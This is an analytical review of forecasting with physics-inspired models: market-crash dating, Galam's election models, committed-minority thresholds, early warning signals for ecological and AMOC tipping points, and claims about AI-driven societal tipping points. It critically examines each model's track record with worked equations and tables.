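The critical time is also a weak basis for predicting the date of a crash. For the daily data before the 1987 crash, Grobys's fit put the critical time 109 trading days after the end of the sample. Two earlier studies of the same period had put it at 158 and 294, and the crash came after 202. Estimates from the monthly data varied even more. The first fit gave a date about three years ahead. Grobys then restarted the fitting from 500 random points, and the 263 runs that worked gave dates between two and 152 years ahead,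 with a median of 95. Half of those runs fitted the data almost exactly as well as the best one.

### The seven technology shares

Earlier in 2025, Grobys had used the standard table in his own forecast. In *Magnificent 7*, Grobys (2025) fitted the formula to the share prices of Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Nvidia, which together made up 34 percent of the S&P 500's value. All seven develop AI or make chips for it. The data ran from May 2016 to 17 January 2025, and Grobys submitted the paper on 1 February. The last column shows how far each share fell from its price on 31 January to its lowest closing price by 13 April.

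| Company | Critical time (2025) | Signature in the original test | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 11 February | No | 27% |
| Alphabet | 14 February | Yes | 29% |
| Apple | 15 May | Yes | 27% |
| Nvidia | 5 June | No | 21% |
| Microsoft | 6 June | Yes | 15% |
| Tesla | 6 June | No | 45% |
| Amazon | 9 June | Yes | 28% |

Grobys regards these falls as support for the model. They were large, and the shares of Alphabet and Meta peaked in February, within two weeks of their critical times. But the four shares with a signature fell by 25 percent on average, while the three without one fell by 31 percent, so an investor who used the test to decide which shares to sell would have done worse than one who sold the other three. The falls were also largely one event, as in November 2010. All seven shares reached their lows on 4 or 8 April, just after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs,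 and the whole S&P 500 fell 17.5 percent.

The dates were inaccurate for the other five companies, whose shares hit bottom five to nine weeks before their critical times and were recovering by then. At the end of October 2025, more than four months after the last critical time, all of the seven shares except Meta's were above their 31 January price, and Nvidia's had gained more than 60 percent. Anyone who had sold all seven in January and waited for a lasting collapse would have missed a large rise.

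The four signatures themselves also look doubtful. The strongest scored −4.13, but in Grobys's later work with shuffled data, a score had to be below about −4.35 to be significant even at the 10 percent level. Although that threshold comes from other data and a slightly different version of the test, it was nearly the same for all three data sets Grobys tried, so the four signatures would probably not be significant in a corrected test.

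It is also hard to say what would have counted as a failure. Grobys says a singularity can take the form of a crash, increasingly violent swings, or continued growth at an accelerating rate. An earlier attempt to date the 2008 crash from data up to the end of 2007 gave August 2011, and another put the end of a gold bubble in March 2007, more than four years too early. Grobys blamed outside events for both misses. Outside events do move markets, but the tariff shock was one too, so a forecaster who counts it as a success can't use the subprime crisis to excuse a miss.

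Even if warnings about AI shares stated the size of the fall and a deadline, they would have to be right more often than chance to show skill, and large falls are common. A share with no trend and yearly volatility of 30 percent, which is modest for a technology company, has about an even chance of falling 20 percent from a peak within any six months.

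## Opinion models: elections, minorities and unrest

Election forecasts are easier to score than forecasts of market crashes, because an election has a fixed date and an official result. Serge Galam has forecast several elections with a model in which people argue in small groups.

### Galam's model

In Galam's model, small groups adopt their majority's opinion and settle ties by shared prejudice. *The Trump Phenomenon an Explanation from Sociophysics* (Galam, 2016) gives the full version, in which people mix into new random groups after each round and a tied group adopts opinion A with probability k.

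Suppose that all groups have four members and every tie goes to A, so k is 1. If a share p of the population supports A, the share after one round is

p′ = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + 6p²(1 − p)².

The terms are the chances that a group contains four, three or two supporters of A. If A starts with 30 percent support, they add up to 0.008 + 0.076 + 0.265, or about 35 percent. Support then rises to 43, 58, 80 and 97 percent over the next four rounds. At the tipping share, a round changes nothing, so p′ = p. Apart from the trivial solutions 0 and 1, this requires 3p² − 5p + 1 = 0, which gives p = (5 − √13)/6, or 23.2 percent. Opinion B, which loses every tie, must start with more than 76.8 percent to survive the debate.

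The 23 percent figure depends on quantities that are hard to observe. The tipping share is 31 percent if ties go to A only 80 percent of the time, and 43 percent if they go to A 60 percent of the time. Group sizes matter as much. Galam finds a tipping share of 15.3 percent when people spend equal time alone and in groups of two, three and four. Adding groups of five in the same proportion raises it to 27.8 percent.

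Inflexible people, who keep their opinion whatever the group decides, shift the threshold further. Take groups of three, which never tie, and let a be the share of the population that always supports A. If nobody on the other side is inflexible, one round gives

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) + a(1 − p)².

The last term counts inflexible supporters who meet two opponents and would otherwise have switched. With no inflexibles, A needs 50 percent initial support to win. This threshold falls to about 44 percent if a is 10 percent, and to 37.5 percent if a is 15 percent. If a is above 17.2 percent, the threshold disappears and A wins from any starting point. In groups of four where ties favour A, an a of about 7 percent is enough to remove the threshold. Inflexible opponents raise A's threshold. Galam (2008), in *Sociophysics*, concludes that once the threshold is gone, the side with more inflexibles is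 certain to win.

Whether people follow local majorities is a separate question. Starnini and colleagues trace the model to earlier work on competing species, so it did not begin with observations of conversations. Brazil reports that Galesic and the physicist Daniel Stein tested this with surveys of 80 students in an MIT dormitory in 2008 and 2009. Majority rule worked best for habits such as exercising and eating salad. On scientific questions, students were more likely to follow someone they considered an expert.

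### Four elections

| Vote | Galam's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| French referendum on the European constitution, May 2005 | No would win | No won with 55% |
| US president, November 2016 | Trump could win if he stirred up prejudices that voters of both parties share | Trump won the Electoral College but received fewer votes than Clinton |
| French president, May 2017 | The opinion model had Marine Le Pen losing; a separate calculation warned that abstention could make her win | Le Pen lost with 33.9% |
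| US president, November 2020 | Trump would win narrowly | Biden won |

The 2005 forecast is the most impressive. Galam made it several months ahead, when others expected a Yes, and describes it as his one precise prediction among many general ones. It followed from a broader claim in 2004 that open debate in most of the countries involved would turn even a huge pro-European majority into a huge hostile one. Of the four countries that held referendums on the constitution in 2005, France and the Netherlands rejected it, while Spain and Luxembourg approved it. Galam later counted the 2016 Brexit vote as a success for the same claim, though the claim specified no date or country.

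Galam's other early successes are even looser matches between forecast and event. The 2008 review includes the "victory" of the French far right in the first round of the 2002 presidential election. Jean-Marie Le Pen came second in that round, and the forecast Galam cites is a newspaper article from April 1998.

For the 2016 election, Galam proposed that a shocking statement first drives away some of a candidate's supporters, but also awakens a dormant prejudice and starts arguments. Ties in those arguments then go to the candidate, so k jumps from 0 to 1. In his illustration, the statement cuts Trump's support from 40 to 16 percent, just above a tipping share of 15.3. Support then recovers to a majority in 18 rounds, although Galam told Brazil that opinion always settles in fewer than ten. In a second illustration, Trump wins if the statement leaves him with 16.4 percent and loses if it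 leaves him with 16.2, a difference too small for any poll to measure.

Galam's forecast of a Trump victory deserves some credit for going against the polls. But his model requires a winner to have the support of more than half of the population, and Trump received 46 percent of the vote to Clinton's 48. Majorities may have formed in the states that decided the election, as the mechanism requires, but Galam did not forecast individual states, so the result can't confirm the mechanism.

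Galam made two forecasts about the French election of 2017. His opinion model agreed with the polls that Le Pen would lose. *Marine Le Pen can breach her glass ceiling* (Galam, 2017) then showed how unequal turnout could reverse the result. If 42 percent of the electorate intend to vote for her and 90 percent of them do so, she gets votes from 37.8 percent of the electorate. If only 65 percent of the other 58 percent vote for her opponent, he gets 37.7 percent and loses. The arithmetic is correct, but it needs no physics. Just before the vote, Galam wrote in *Abstention, France's Last Temptation* that he was not claiming this would happen, only that it could.

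Final polls gave Le Pen 38 percent, four points more than she received. *Unavowed Abstention Can Overturn Poll Predictions* (Galam, 2018) concludes that the abstention Galam had predicted did occur, but at her expense. If the polls were exact, her supporters turned out at about 84 percent of the rate of Macron's. But some voters may instead have changed their minds. And if unequal turnout counts as confirming the warning whichever candidate it hurts, the warning was not very informative.

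Counting only forecasts from the opinion model, Galam named three of four winners, if we ignore the condition attached to the 2016 forecast. Coin tosses would do at least as well 31 percent of the time. Final polls also pointed to three of the four, missing only 2016, though Galam's 2005 forecast came much earlier than the final polls.

### Could any result have counted against it?

*Will Trump win again in the 2020 election?* (Galam, 2020) applied the model to Trump's second campaign, and the forecast failed. Galam (2021) argued in *Sociophysics*, a talk subtitled "what was right with my failed prediction", that a massive Biden victory would have shown that the model lacked an important ingredient. Because Biden won narrowly, Galam considered the model robust and blamed the failure on his rough estimates of the inflexibles and the prejudices.

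So he accepted that one result would have counted against the model, but he specified that result after the election. "Narrowly" also depends on the measure, since Biden led by 4.5 points nationally but about 43,000 votes in three states decided the Electoral College. A near miss is weak evidence when most recent US elections have been close. A forecaster with no model who predicted a narrow Trump win would have come just as close.

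The rough estimates are a bigger problem, because they largely determine the forecast. Galam (2025), in *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics*, varies both the tie-breaking prejudice and the share of contrarians, who oppose whatever majority they meet. For most combinations, initial support doesn't affect which side wins. In groups of three, a population with more than one-sixth contrarians always drifts to 50–50. The model can therefore produce a landslide, an upset or a tie, depending on traits that Galam describes as invisible to the people who have them. Anyone who estimates those traits after the vote can fit almost any result. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) extends the model again.

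Galam reasonably defends his model by arguing that wrong inputs can ruin a forecast from a correct theory. A weather forecast can fail because a few stations report the wrong pressure, but meteorologists measure pressure separately from the storm they are forecasting. For a comparable test, Galam would have to estimate prejudices and inflexibles from surveys before a campaign, publish those estimates with a forecast for each state, and compare his errors with those of the polls. He seems to have published no forecast for the 2024 US election, though *Kinetic exchange opinion dynamics for the battleground-states* (2024) applied another physics-style model to the states expected to decide it.

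### Models fitted to real votes

The voter model is even simpler. Each person occasionally copies the opinion of a randomly chosen contact. Juan Fernández-Gracia and colleagues tested a version of it in *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?* (2013). They used commuting records to estimate how often residents of one US county meet residents of another, and added random changes of opinion to represent all other influences. The model reproduced how widely the parties' vote shares varied between counties in presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. It also reproduced how the similarity between counties falls by about the same amount each time the distance between them doubles.

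This is a much better test than predicting the winner, because each election supplies results from thousands of counties. *Persistence in voting behavior* (2015) extended this work, finding that copying among commuters also reproduces how results fluctuate over time. *Voting Contagion* (2016) fitted a model of peer influence to county results back to 1920. According to *Social Influence with Recurrent Mobility with multiple options* (2018), US elections are an easy case because two parties share the vote roughly evenly, and the question in the 2013 paper's title is still open for parties with a vote share close to zero or one.

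The rule treats both parties alike, so it gives a forecaster no reason to expect either to win. Nearby counties could also vote alike without copying, because they share industries, income levels and churches. A new motorway linking two counties' workers would help to separate these explanations. If copying is at work, the two counties' votes should converge faster than those of similar counties without a new road.

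The best-tested regularity in voting is how votes are distributed among candidates on the same party list. In some countries people vote for individuals on a list, and those with the most votes take the party's seats. In *Scaling and universality in proportional elections*, Santo Fortunato and Claudio Castellano divided each candidate's votes by the average for their list and found nearly the same distribution in Italy, Poland and Finland, across different years. The distribution is lognormal, and *On the Power-Law Tails of Vote Distributions in Proportional Elections* (2016) gives its parameters as μ = −0.54 and σ² = 1.08. With those values, the median candidate gets 58 percent of the list's average, and about one in 50 gets more than five times the average.

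*Universality in voting behavior* (Chatterjee, Mitrović and Fortunato, 2012) tested this claim in 15 countries. Denmark, which was not in the original study, fitted the curve. Slovenia, Greece, Switzerland, Brazil and Uruguay did not, although they also use open lists. The researchers attributed this to differences in election rules, such as Brazil's huge districts and Uruguay's votes for sub-lists instead of individuals. Such explanations are easy to find afterwards, since every country has some unusual rule. Estonia provides better evidence, because its results did not match the curve until 2002, when it adopted open lists like Italy's and Poland's.

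The regularity is real, but it holds only for a particular kind of election. Chatterjee and colleagues found that election rules matter more than country or historical period, so a universal pattern can still depend on institutions. The pattern also doesn't establish its cause. *On the Power-Law Tails of Vote Distributions in Proportional Elections* notes that a later model, based on something like contagion, reproduces the lognormal equally well.

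Bounded-confidence models have had far less testing. They place opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that two people who talk move closer only if their opinions already differ by less than some amount ε. If opinions start evenly spread, the population ends up in roughly 1/(2ε) separate camps, so it reaches consensus when ε is large and splits into factions when ε is small. This is a plausible account of polarisation, but researchers have mostly studied it in simulations and have rarely measured ε in real people. *Modelling the Impact of Scandals* (2021) uses a similar limit, which it calls an openness radius, to explain the French election of 2017. Scandals push its simulated voters away from their candidates, and those with no candidate left within range abstain. The paper says this explains the 22 percent abstention in the first round. But the modellers already knew that figure, and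 general disgust with politicians could explain it equally well.

### How large a minority has to be

Galam's inflexibles are one version of the popular idea that a small committed group can convert everyone else once it reaches a critical mass. Published figures for the critical mass vary widely.

The most quoted threshold, 10 percent, comes from simulations in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011) by Jierui Xie and colleagues. Each simulated person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. A speaker voices one opinion to a listener. If the listener already holds it, both people keep only that opinion, and if not, the listener adds it. Committed people hold A and never change. When they make up less than about 10 percent of the population, the time they need to convert everyone else grows exponentially with population size, so they practically never succeed in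 a large population. Above that share, they succeed quickly. The rule makes conversion easy, because a supporter of B who hears A once then holds both.

Damon Centola and colleagues tested the idea on people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people, who were matched in pairs and earned money if they gave the same name to a picture of a face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. Minorities of about 25 percent or more changed the group's name, while smaller ones failed. One person was 3 to 5 percent of a group, so the experiment can't locate the threshold precisely. People can also give up a name for a stranger's face more easily than they can change their religion or their vote.

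Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the same game with language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). Groups of agents settled on shared names without central instruction, and enough committed agents could overturn a name. The number needed depended on the model and on which name the group had started with.

The copying rule at the start of this report suggests why the figures differ so much. Suppose everyone supports B except a share c of the group, who always choose A. The others follow the tanh curve and respond to the average opinion of the whole group, including the committed members. The state in which most people support B disappears when c passes a critical value, which depends on the strength of copying, J/T:

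| J/T | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 5 | 32% |

Strong copying protects the majority, because each person mostly sees others who support B. As J/T changes, the same rule therefore gives committed shares from Xie's 10 percent to Centola's 25 percent and beyond. The share needed also depends on whether ordinary members prefer one option. At a J/T of 3, it falls from 24 to 15 percent if they would choose A 73 percent of the time in an evenly split group, and rises to 34 percent if they prefer B by the same amount. This fits Ashery's finding that the starting name mattered. De Marzo and colleagues' 2026 measurements of copying strength and bias provide the inputs for such a calculation.

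No single critical mass therefore applies to people or AI agents in general. Three compromised agents in a group of 24 make up 12.5 percent, which is enough to turn the group if J/T is 1.5 but not if it is 3. An operator who relied on the well-known 25 percent threshold would feel safe in both cases. Small groups can also turn by chance below the threshold, so the operator should run the actual group many times with different numbers of committed agents and record how often it turns.

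### Turchin's forecast of unrest

In a letter to *Nature* in 2010, Peter Turchin, an ecologist who studies history with mathematical models, forecast growing political instability in the United States and western Europe, with a peak around 2020. His model tracks pressures on a whole society, such as stagnating wages, too many educated people competing for elite positions, and rising public debt. He also noted that American unrest had peaked about every 50 years, around 1870, 1920 and 1970. The forecast did well on direction and date. The United States had mass protests and riots in 2020 and an attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A review that Turchin published with Andrey Korotayev in 2020 found that demonstrations and riots had risen sharply during the decade in the US, the UK and several other European countries. But Turchin had not said how much unrest would count as success, and he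 helped to judge the result. Protests also increased in much of the rest of the world, so the rise may have had causes outside his model, and a pandemic and a police killing that the model could not have predicted contributed heavily to the events of 2020. Turchin deserves credit for a risky public forecast that came true, but three earlier peaks and one success are too few to show that the cycle is real or that his model could date the next peak.

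## Early warning signals of tipping points

Turchin forecast unrest by measuring the pressures on a society. Another method uses how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances, without measuring the pressures on it. Many systems recover more slowly as they approach certain kinds of tipping point, an effect physicists call critical slowing down. If the slowing is detectable in ordinary data, it could give warning of a collapse before anyone understands the cause. Ecologists and climate scientists have tested the idea for about two decades, and some writers now claim that AI could push society past tipping points too.

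### How recovery slows

Let x be a system's distance from its normal state, such as the number of fish in a lake minus the usual number. In each period a fraction a of that distance remains, and a random shock adds to it:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise.

Here, a is the fraction of a disturbance that carries over from one period to the next. If a is 0.5, about 3 percent of the disturbance remains after five periods. If a is 0.9, about 59 percent remains. If a reaches 1, disturbances never fade and the system no longer has a normal state to return to.

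Slower recovery also means larger fluctuations, because old shocks are still present when new ones arrive. Suppose the shocks have variance s². Multiplying x by a multiplies its variance V by a², so V settles where V = a²V + s², which gives

V = s²/(1 − a²).

As a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, from 1.33s² to 5.26s², although the shocks are no larger. Successive values also become more alike, because the correlation between each value and the next (the lag-1 autocorrelation) equals a. Analysts therefore look for a rise in both variance and autocorrelation. They usually remove the long-term trend from a record, then recalculate the two figures in a window that slides along it. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) compiles the standard techniques.

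The copying rule for opinions slows down in the same way. In the group with J/T at 1.5, 93 percent hold B. If an outside push towards A grows, the majority for B collapses when the push reaches 0.21.

| Push towards A | a | Variance, in multiples of s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.54 | 1.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 1.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.87 | 4.1 |

About halfway to the tipping point, the variance has grown by only a fifth. Most of the increase comes just before tipping. Distinguishing a = 0.39 from a = 0.54 with reasonable confidence takes about 300 readings at each stage, so the early part of the slowing can easily go undetected in a short record.

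### When the signals mislead

The theory assumes that conditions change slowly compared with how fast the system recovers. If they change fast, the system lags behind and the signals come late. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated a system under fast change and found that variance rose sharply only long after conditions had passed the critical value. Fast change can also tip some systems before conditions reach the critical value.

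The shocks must also be small. A large enough shock can tip a system that was still recovering normally, without any slowing beforehand.

A system can reach a tipping point without warning even when conditions change slowly and shocks are small. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) showed that fairly simple model ecosystems can collapse while the usual indicators stay flat. Recovery from shocks may slow in a combination of variables that the observer isn't tracking.

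Warning signals can also appear when no tipping point is near. In the copying rule without an outside push, recovery slows as J/T approaches 1, but past that value the group's lean grows smoothly and shrinks again if J/T falls. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show warning signals and never have a critical transition. So someone who finds slower recovery still needs separate evidence that a tipping point exists.

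### Yeast, lakes and the problem of chosen collapses

The method works well when an experimenter controls the conditions. Yeast cells break down table sugar outside their walls and share the product, so a population that becomes too sparse can't feed itself and dies out. In 2012 Lei Dai and colleagues at MIT diluted many yeast populations every day, some more heavily than others. The more heavily diluted populations were closer to the tipping point, and their fluctuations were larger and lasted longer, as the theory predicts.

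Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tried the method on a whole ecosystem. They gradually added largemouth bass to Peter Lake in Wisconsin, where smaller fish dominated, and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. According to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, variance and autocorrelation rose as the lake approached its critical point. Carpenter's team saw the warning signs more than a year before the change in the food web was complete.

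Researchers often test early warning signals on historical records of systems that have already collapsed or shifted, such as a failed fishery or a past ice age. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed why such tests overstate the signals' reliability. They simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size, and they kept conditions constant so that no tipping point was approaching. The population still died out by chance in 266 of 1,000 runs. In the data leading up to those collapses, they found rising variance and autocorrelation more often than in the runs as a whole.

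Warning signals can appear before a chance extinction because a population that dies out by chance has to fall quickly, before its natural growth pulls it back. This rapid fall makes successive values more alike and spreads them out. The signals should not count as successes even though the populations died out, because at the time of the warning each population was still likely to recover and conditions had not deteriorated. A fair test has to include systems that survived, which the tests of the LPPLS formula on known crashes also left out.

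O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used long plankton records from nine lakes. They classified the changes in plant and animal plankton separately for each lake, which gave 18 cases. Only four looked like a true critical transition, and several others changed abruptly in ways that didn't fit one. The team then tested whether warning methods could tell 44 series that were heading for a critical transition from 242 that weren't. For each method, they prepared the data in whichever way gave the best results on the transitioning lakes.

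The best method, which combined data on several kinds of plankton, was right 59 percent of the time on monthly data and 71 percent on yearly data. Both uncertainty ranges include 50 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing. The traditional method, which applies a sliding window to a single series, was right 29 percent of the time on yearly data.

The shortage of true tipping points may matter more than the weakness of the methods, because a method for detecting their approach can't do well where few exist. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that most studies of ecosystem tipping points use models instead of data, and cites a large analysis of field data in which thresholds were rarely detectable.

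Machine learning has not yet solved this problem. O'Brien and colleagues also tested EWSNet, a neural network trained to recognise approaching transitions. On monthly data it gave a warning for 92 percent of the series heading for a transition, but also for 80 percent of the others. A version trained on rescaled data warned for 12 percent of the transitioning series and 23 percent of the rest, so a warning from it was slight evidence that no transition was coming. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) reports that such methods can find tipping points in artificial data but have had little testing on real data.

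One real-world test went better. Live Science's *AI can predict 'tipping points' for future disasters* describes a neural network that Gang Yan of Tongji University and colleagues trained mainly on simple simulated systems. After they gave it satellite data from two regions of Central Africa where forest had turned into savannah, it correctly predicted the change in a third. This was an out-of-sample test, but the forest had disappeared there too. Yan's group would have to test the network on forests that survived to find out how often it raises false alarms.

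### Variance without slowing in markets

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, looked for the signals in five US and European stock indices. They found no clear rise in autocorrelation before any of the major crashes they studied, and concluded that crashes are not critical transitions. This counts against the LPPLS model's assumption that a crash is a critical point. But slowing is hard to find in markets, because traders could profit from any slow, predictable recovery from a shock, and their trades would speed it up.

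Variance did rise before the crashes. In the formula s²/(1 − a²), larger shocks raise the variance even if a stays the same, so variance can rise without any slowing. Guttal and colleagues think this is what happened.

Rising variance could still be a useful alarm, but its record is modest. In 115 years of daily Dow Jones data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods of strongly rising variance. They matched nine to a crash or a smaller crisis and counted seven as false alarms. The matched signals came three months to five years before the event. About a third of the dates in the record fall in the five years before one of the eight crises they list, so 16 dates picked at random would produce five or six matches.

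### A date for the Atlantic

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. It also carries salt north, which makes the water there dense enough to sink and keeps the circulation going. If the circulation weakens, less salt arrives, which can weaken it further. A collapse would severely affect the climate of the North Atlantic region.

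*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used early warning signals to estimate when that circulation (the AMOC) would collapse. Instruments have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, so the paper instead used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in part of the North Atlantic, after subtracting twice the average global warming.

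They assumed a common type of tipping point, in which the speed of recovery falls as the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. Variance is inversely proportional to the speed of recovery, so

remaining distance ∝ 1/variance².

If the variance doubles while the shocks stay the same size, three quarters of the distance to the tipping point is gone. The Ditlevsens assumed that this distance had shrunk at a constant rate since 1924, and extended that trend to zero. Their best estimate for the collapse was 2065, with a 95 percent range from 2037 to 2109.

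A simplified version of the calculation shows how sensitive the date is. It uses only the variances for 1924 and for 1995, the middle of the last 50-year window.

| Rise in variance, 1924 to 1995 | Share of the distance gone | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 2156 |
| 30% | 41% | 2098 |
| 40% | 49% | 2069 |
| 50% | 56% | 2052 |
| 60% | 61% | 2041 |

A variance estimated from 50 years of data has a standard error of about 14 percent by the Ditlevsens' formula, so sampling error alone could move the date from one end of this table to the other. Their full method uses the whole record and is more precise, but only if the model is right.

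The estimate also depends on the choice of substitute. When the Ditlevsens subtracted the global warming once instead of twice, the estimate moved from 2065 to 2123, with a range that ended in 2288. They argue that subtracting it twice agrees best with more direct estimates of the circulation. The published range was originally 2025 to 2095, according to Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*. To their credit, the Ditlevsens published their code and corrected it after finding two errors, which they describe in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024). The range in the corrected paper starts 12 years later.

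Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) argued in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* that nobody can get a usable date this way, even if the AMOC is approaching a tipping point. They examined the model's assumptions, the choice of substitute, and how the temperature records were made. Ships covered the ocean unevenly in the past, and the compilers filled the gaps with estimates. These estimates vary less than real measurements, so variance can rise simply because later decades have fewer gaps. The dispute continues, and Morr and eight co-authors returned to the Ditlevsens' method in 2026.

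More generally, Lohmann notes that researchers can't check the method on earlier cases, because no one has ever observed a collapse caused by human emissions. People use the signals because they don't require a realistic model of the ocean, but it takes such a model to tell whether slowing precedes a total collapse or a minor rearrangement of currents. In several climate models, the strength of the AMOC itself shows no warning signal before the AMOC collapses.

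Climate models also suggest that the record is too short. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found signals up to 250 years before a simulated collapse, but detecting them required about 550 years of monitoring.

*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) found declining stability in the same part of the North Atlantic in both observations and climate models, and concluded that the models overestimate how stable the AMOC is. But the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber told the Science Media Centre that a study of 34 climate models strongly suggests the AMOC is not close to a tipping point now or in the near future.

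*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop of 61 experts. They broadly agreed that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) will weaken as the planet warms, but disagreed about whether it has already weakened and whether it can tip under realistic warming. They also broadly agreed that statistical early warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, partly because of false alarms.

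One response is to look for signals with a known physical cause. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) simulated a collapse and found that, a few decades earlier, the Gulf Stream had jumped 219 km north within two years. Such a shift is easier to check than a rise in variance because satellites can track the current's path, but so far the finding comes from a single ocean model.

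The estimated date is unreliable, but that doesn't mean the AMOC is safe. A government can reasonably treat a collapse as a serious possibility and cut emissions to make it less likely, but it shouldn't plan around a collapse in 2065.

### Thresholds for AI and society

In March 2026, Thomä and Caldecott proposed in *Silicon Boundaries* that AI and related technologies have thresholds like the planetary boundaries of environmental science. They listed nine categories, from shared information to financial stability. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's web page for the programme, also titled *Silicon Boundaries*, now lists 45 boundaries. According to the report, the definitions and thresholds are still being prepared.

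Thomä and Caldecott define a boundary as the point where a technology's contribution to instability outweighs its benefits, and add that crossing it can trigger irreversible tipping points. But this break-even point is different from a tipping point. Suppose the benefit of using a technology for x hours a day is 4x and the harm is x². Harm overtakes benefit at four hours, but nothing changes suddenly there, and someone who cuts back to three hours is better off again. A society could also reach a tipping point while the benefits still exceeded the harm. So even an accurate measurement of the break-even point would not be evidence of a point of no return.

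Their evidence of harm has a similar gap. They cite a finding that loneliness raises the risk of death by 26 percent, and suggest that a tipping point could be as bad for health as turning most people into chain smokers. That finding is a reason to take loneliness seriously, but it doesn't show that loneliness becomes self-reinforcing above some level.

One of Thomä and Caldecott's diagrams lists screen time, the spread of digital services and computing power as candidate measures, with question marks where the climate version has 1.5°C. They acknowledge that they don't know at what level the harms outweigh the benefits. The press release had a bolder title, *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026).

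In that release, Thomä says the thresholds aren't fixed, because regulation, education and strong institutions can move them outwards. A moving threshold can still be useful if we can calculate or measure how far it moves, as we can with the formula for the tipping share in Galam's model. Otherwise, someone could explain any stable society by saying the threshold had moved outwards and any unstable one by saying it had moved inwards, so no outcome could count against the theory.

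Thomä contrasts this with the climate, where the physical thresholds are "relatively clear", but they are less clear than that suggests. The 1.5°C figure is a target that governments agreed on. According to a Utrecht University release in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026), the AMOC may have no fixed temperature threshold, because the speed of warming also matters.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues more carefully that smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and lost jobs, could accumulate and reinforce one another. They would weaken institutions until a modest shock caused an irreversible collapse. Discussions of existential risk more often imagine a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. In the equation for slowing down, this weakening of institutions corresponds to a slow rise in *a*, so that society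 recovers less and less from each disturbance.

The argument gives a possible mechanism, and Kasirzadeh doesn't present it as a forecast. Threshold values are outside the paper's scope, and the time axis of its main diagram has no units. Its detailed scenario, set in 2040, is a thought experiment. The argument is a good reason to study how AI harms interact, but it gives no way to estimate how close a collapse is.

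| Claim | Variable measured | Threshold | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMOC collapse (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen) | Sea surface temperature | Estimated, with a disputed model | 150 years, monthly |
| Silicon Boundaries (Thomä and Caldecott) | Not yet chosen | Posited | No series specified |
| Accumulative AI risk (Kasirzadeh) | None | Posited | None |

The AMOC claim is the strongest of the three by these standards, but most specialists at the 2026 workshop didn't think its method was ready for use. The business school IMD nevertheless expresses the distance to an AI tipping point in minutes before midnight, and its AI Safety Clock moved to 18 minutes in 2026. Those minutes summarise a judgement about technology and regulation, so they can't be used to work out when the tipping point would come.

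Researchers could begin to test Kasirzadeh's idea by choosing a frequent disturbance, such as ransomware attacks on hospitals, and recording how long services take to return to normal. If AI is reducing resilience, recovery from attacks of similar size should take longer over time, especially at the institutions most exposed to AI.

The main obstacle would be a shortage of data. An annual survey of public trust that began when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would have about five readings by now, but detecting a modest slowdown in recovery takes hundreds. More frequent surveys would help only if trust recovers quickly, because readings taken during one slow recovery largely repeat each other. AI may also be changing faster than institutions recover, and the theory applies only when change is slow compared with recovery.

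Groups of AI agents are a much better subject, because researchers can experiment on them as Dai and colleagues did on yeast. They could switch a few agents to a minority opinion, count how many rounds the group takes to recover, and repeat this while slowly adding committed agents. They should also run groups with no added committed agents, to learn how often recovery slows by chance.

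## Contagion models: epidemics, banks and networks of AI agents

Early warning signals give an indirect estimate of how close a system is to a threshold, based on how the system fluctuates. In an epidemic, researchers can estimate the threshold quantity directly by counting how many people each patient infects. Modellers have applied the same idea to failing banks and, more recently, to AI agents that pass on one another's mistakes.

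### The branching threshold

Let R be the average number of new cases that each case directly causes. One case leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

R is the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak averages two cases, including the first, when R is 0.5, and ten when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the average has no limit, and an outbreak can grow until it runs short of people to infect. The same rule holds for any event that triggers more events of its kind. *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026) applies it to seizures that set off further seizures.

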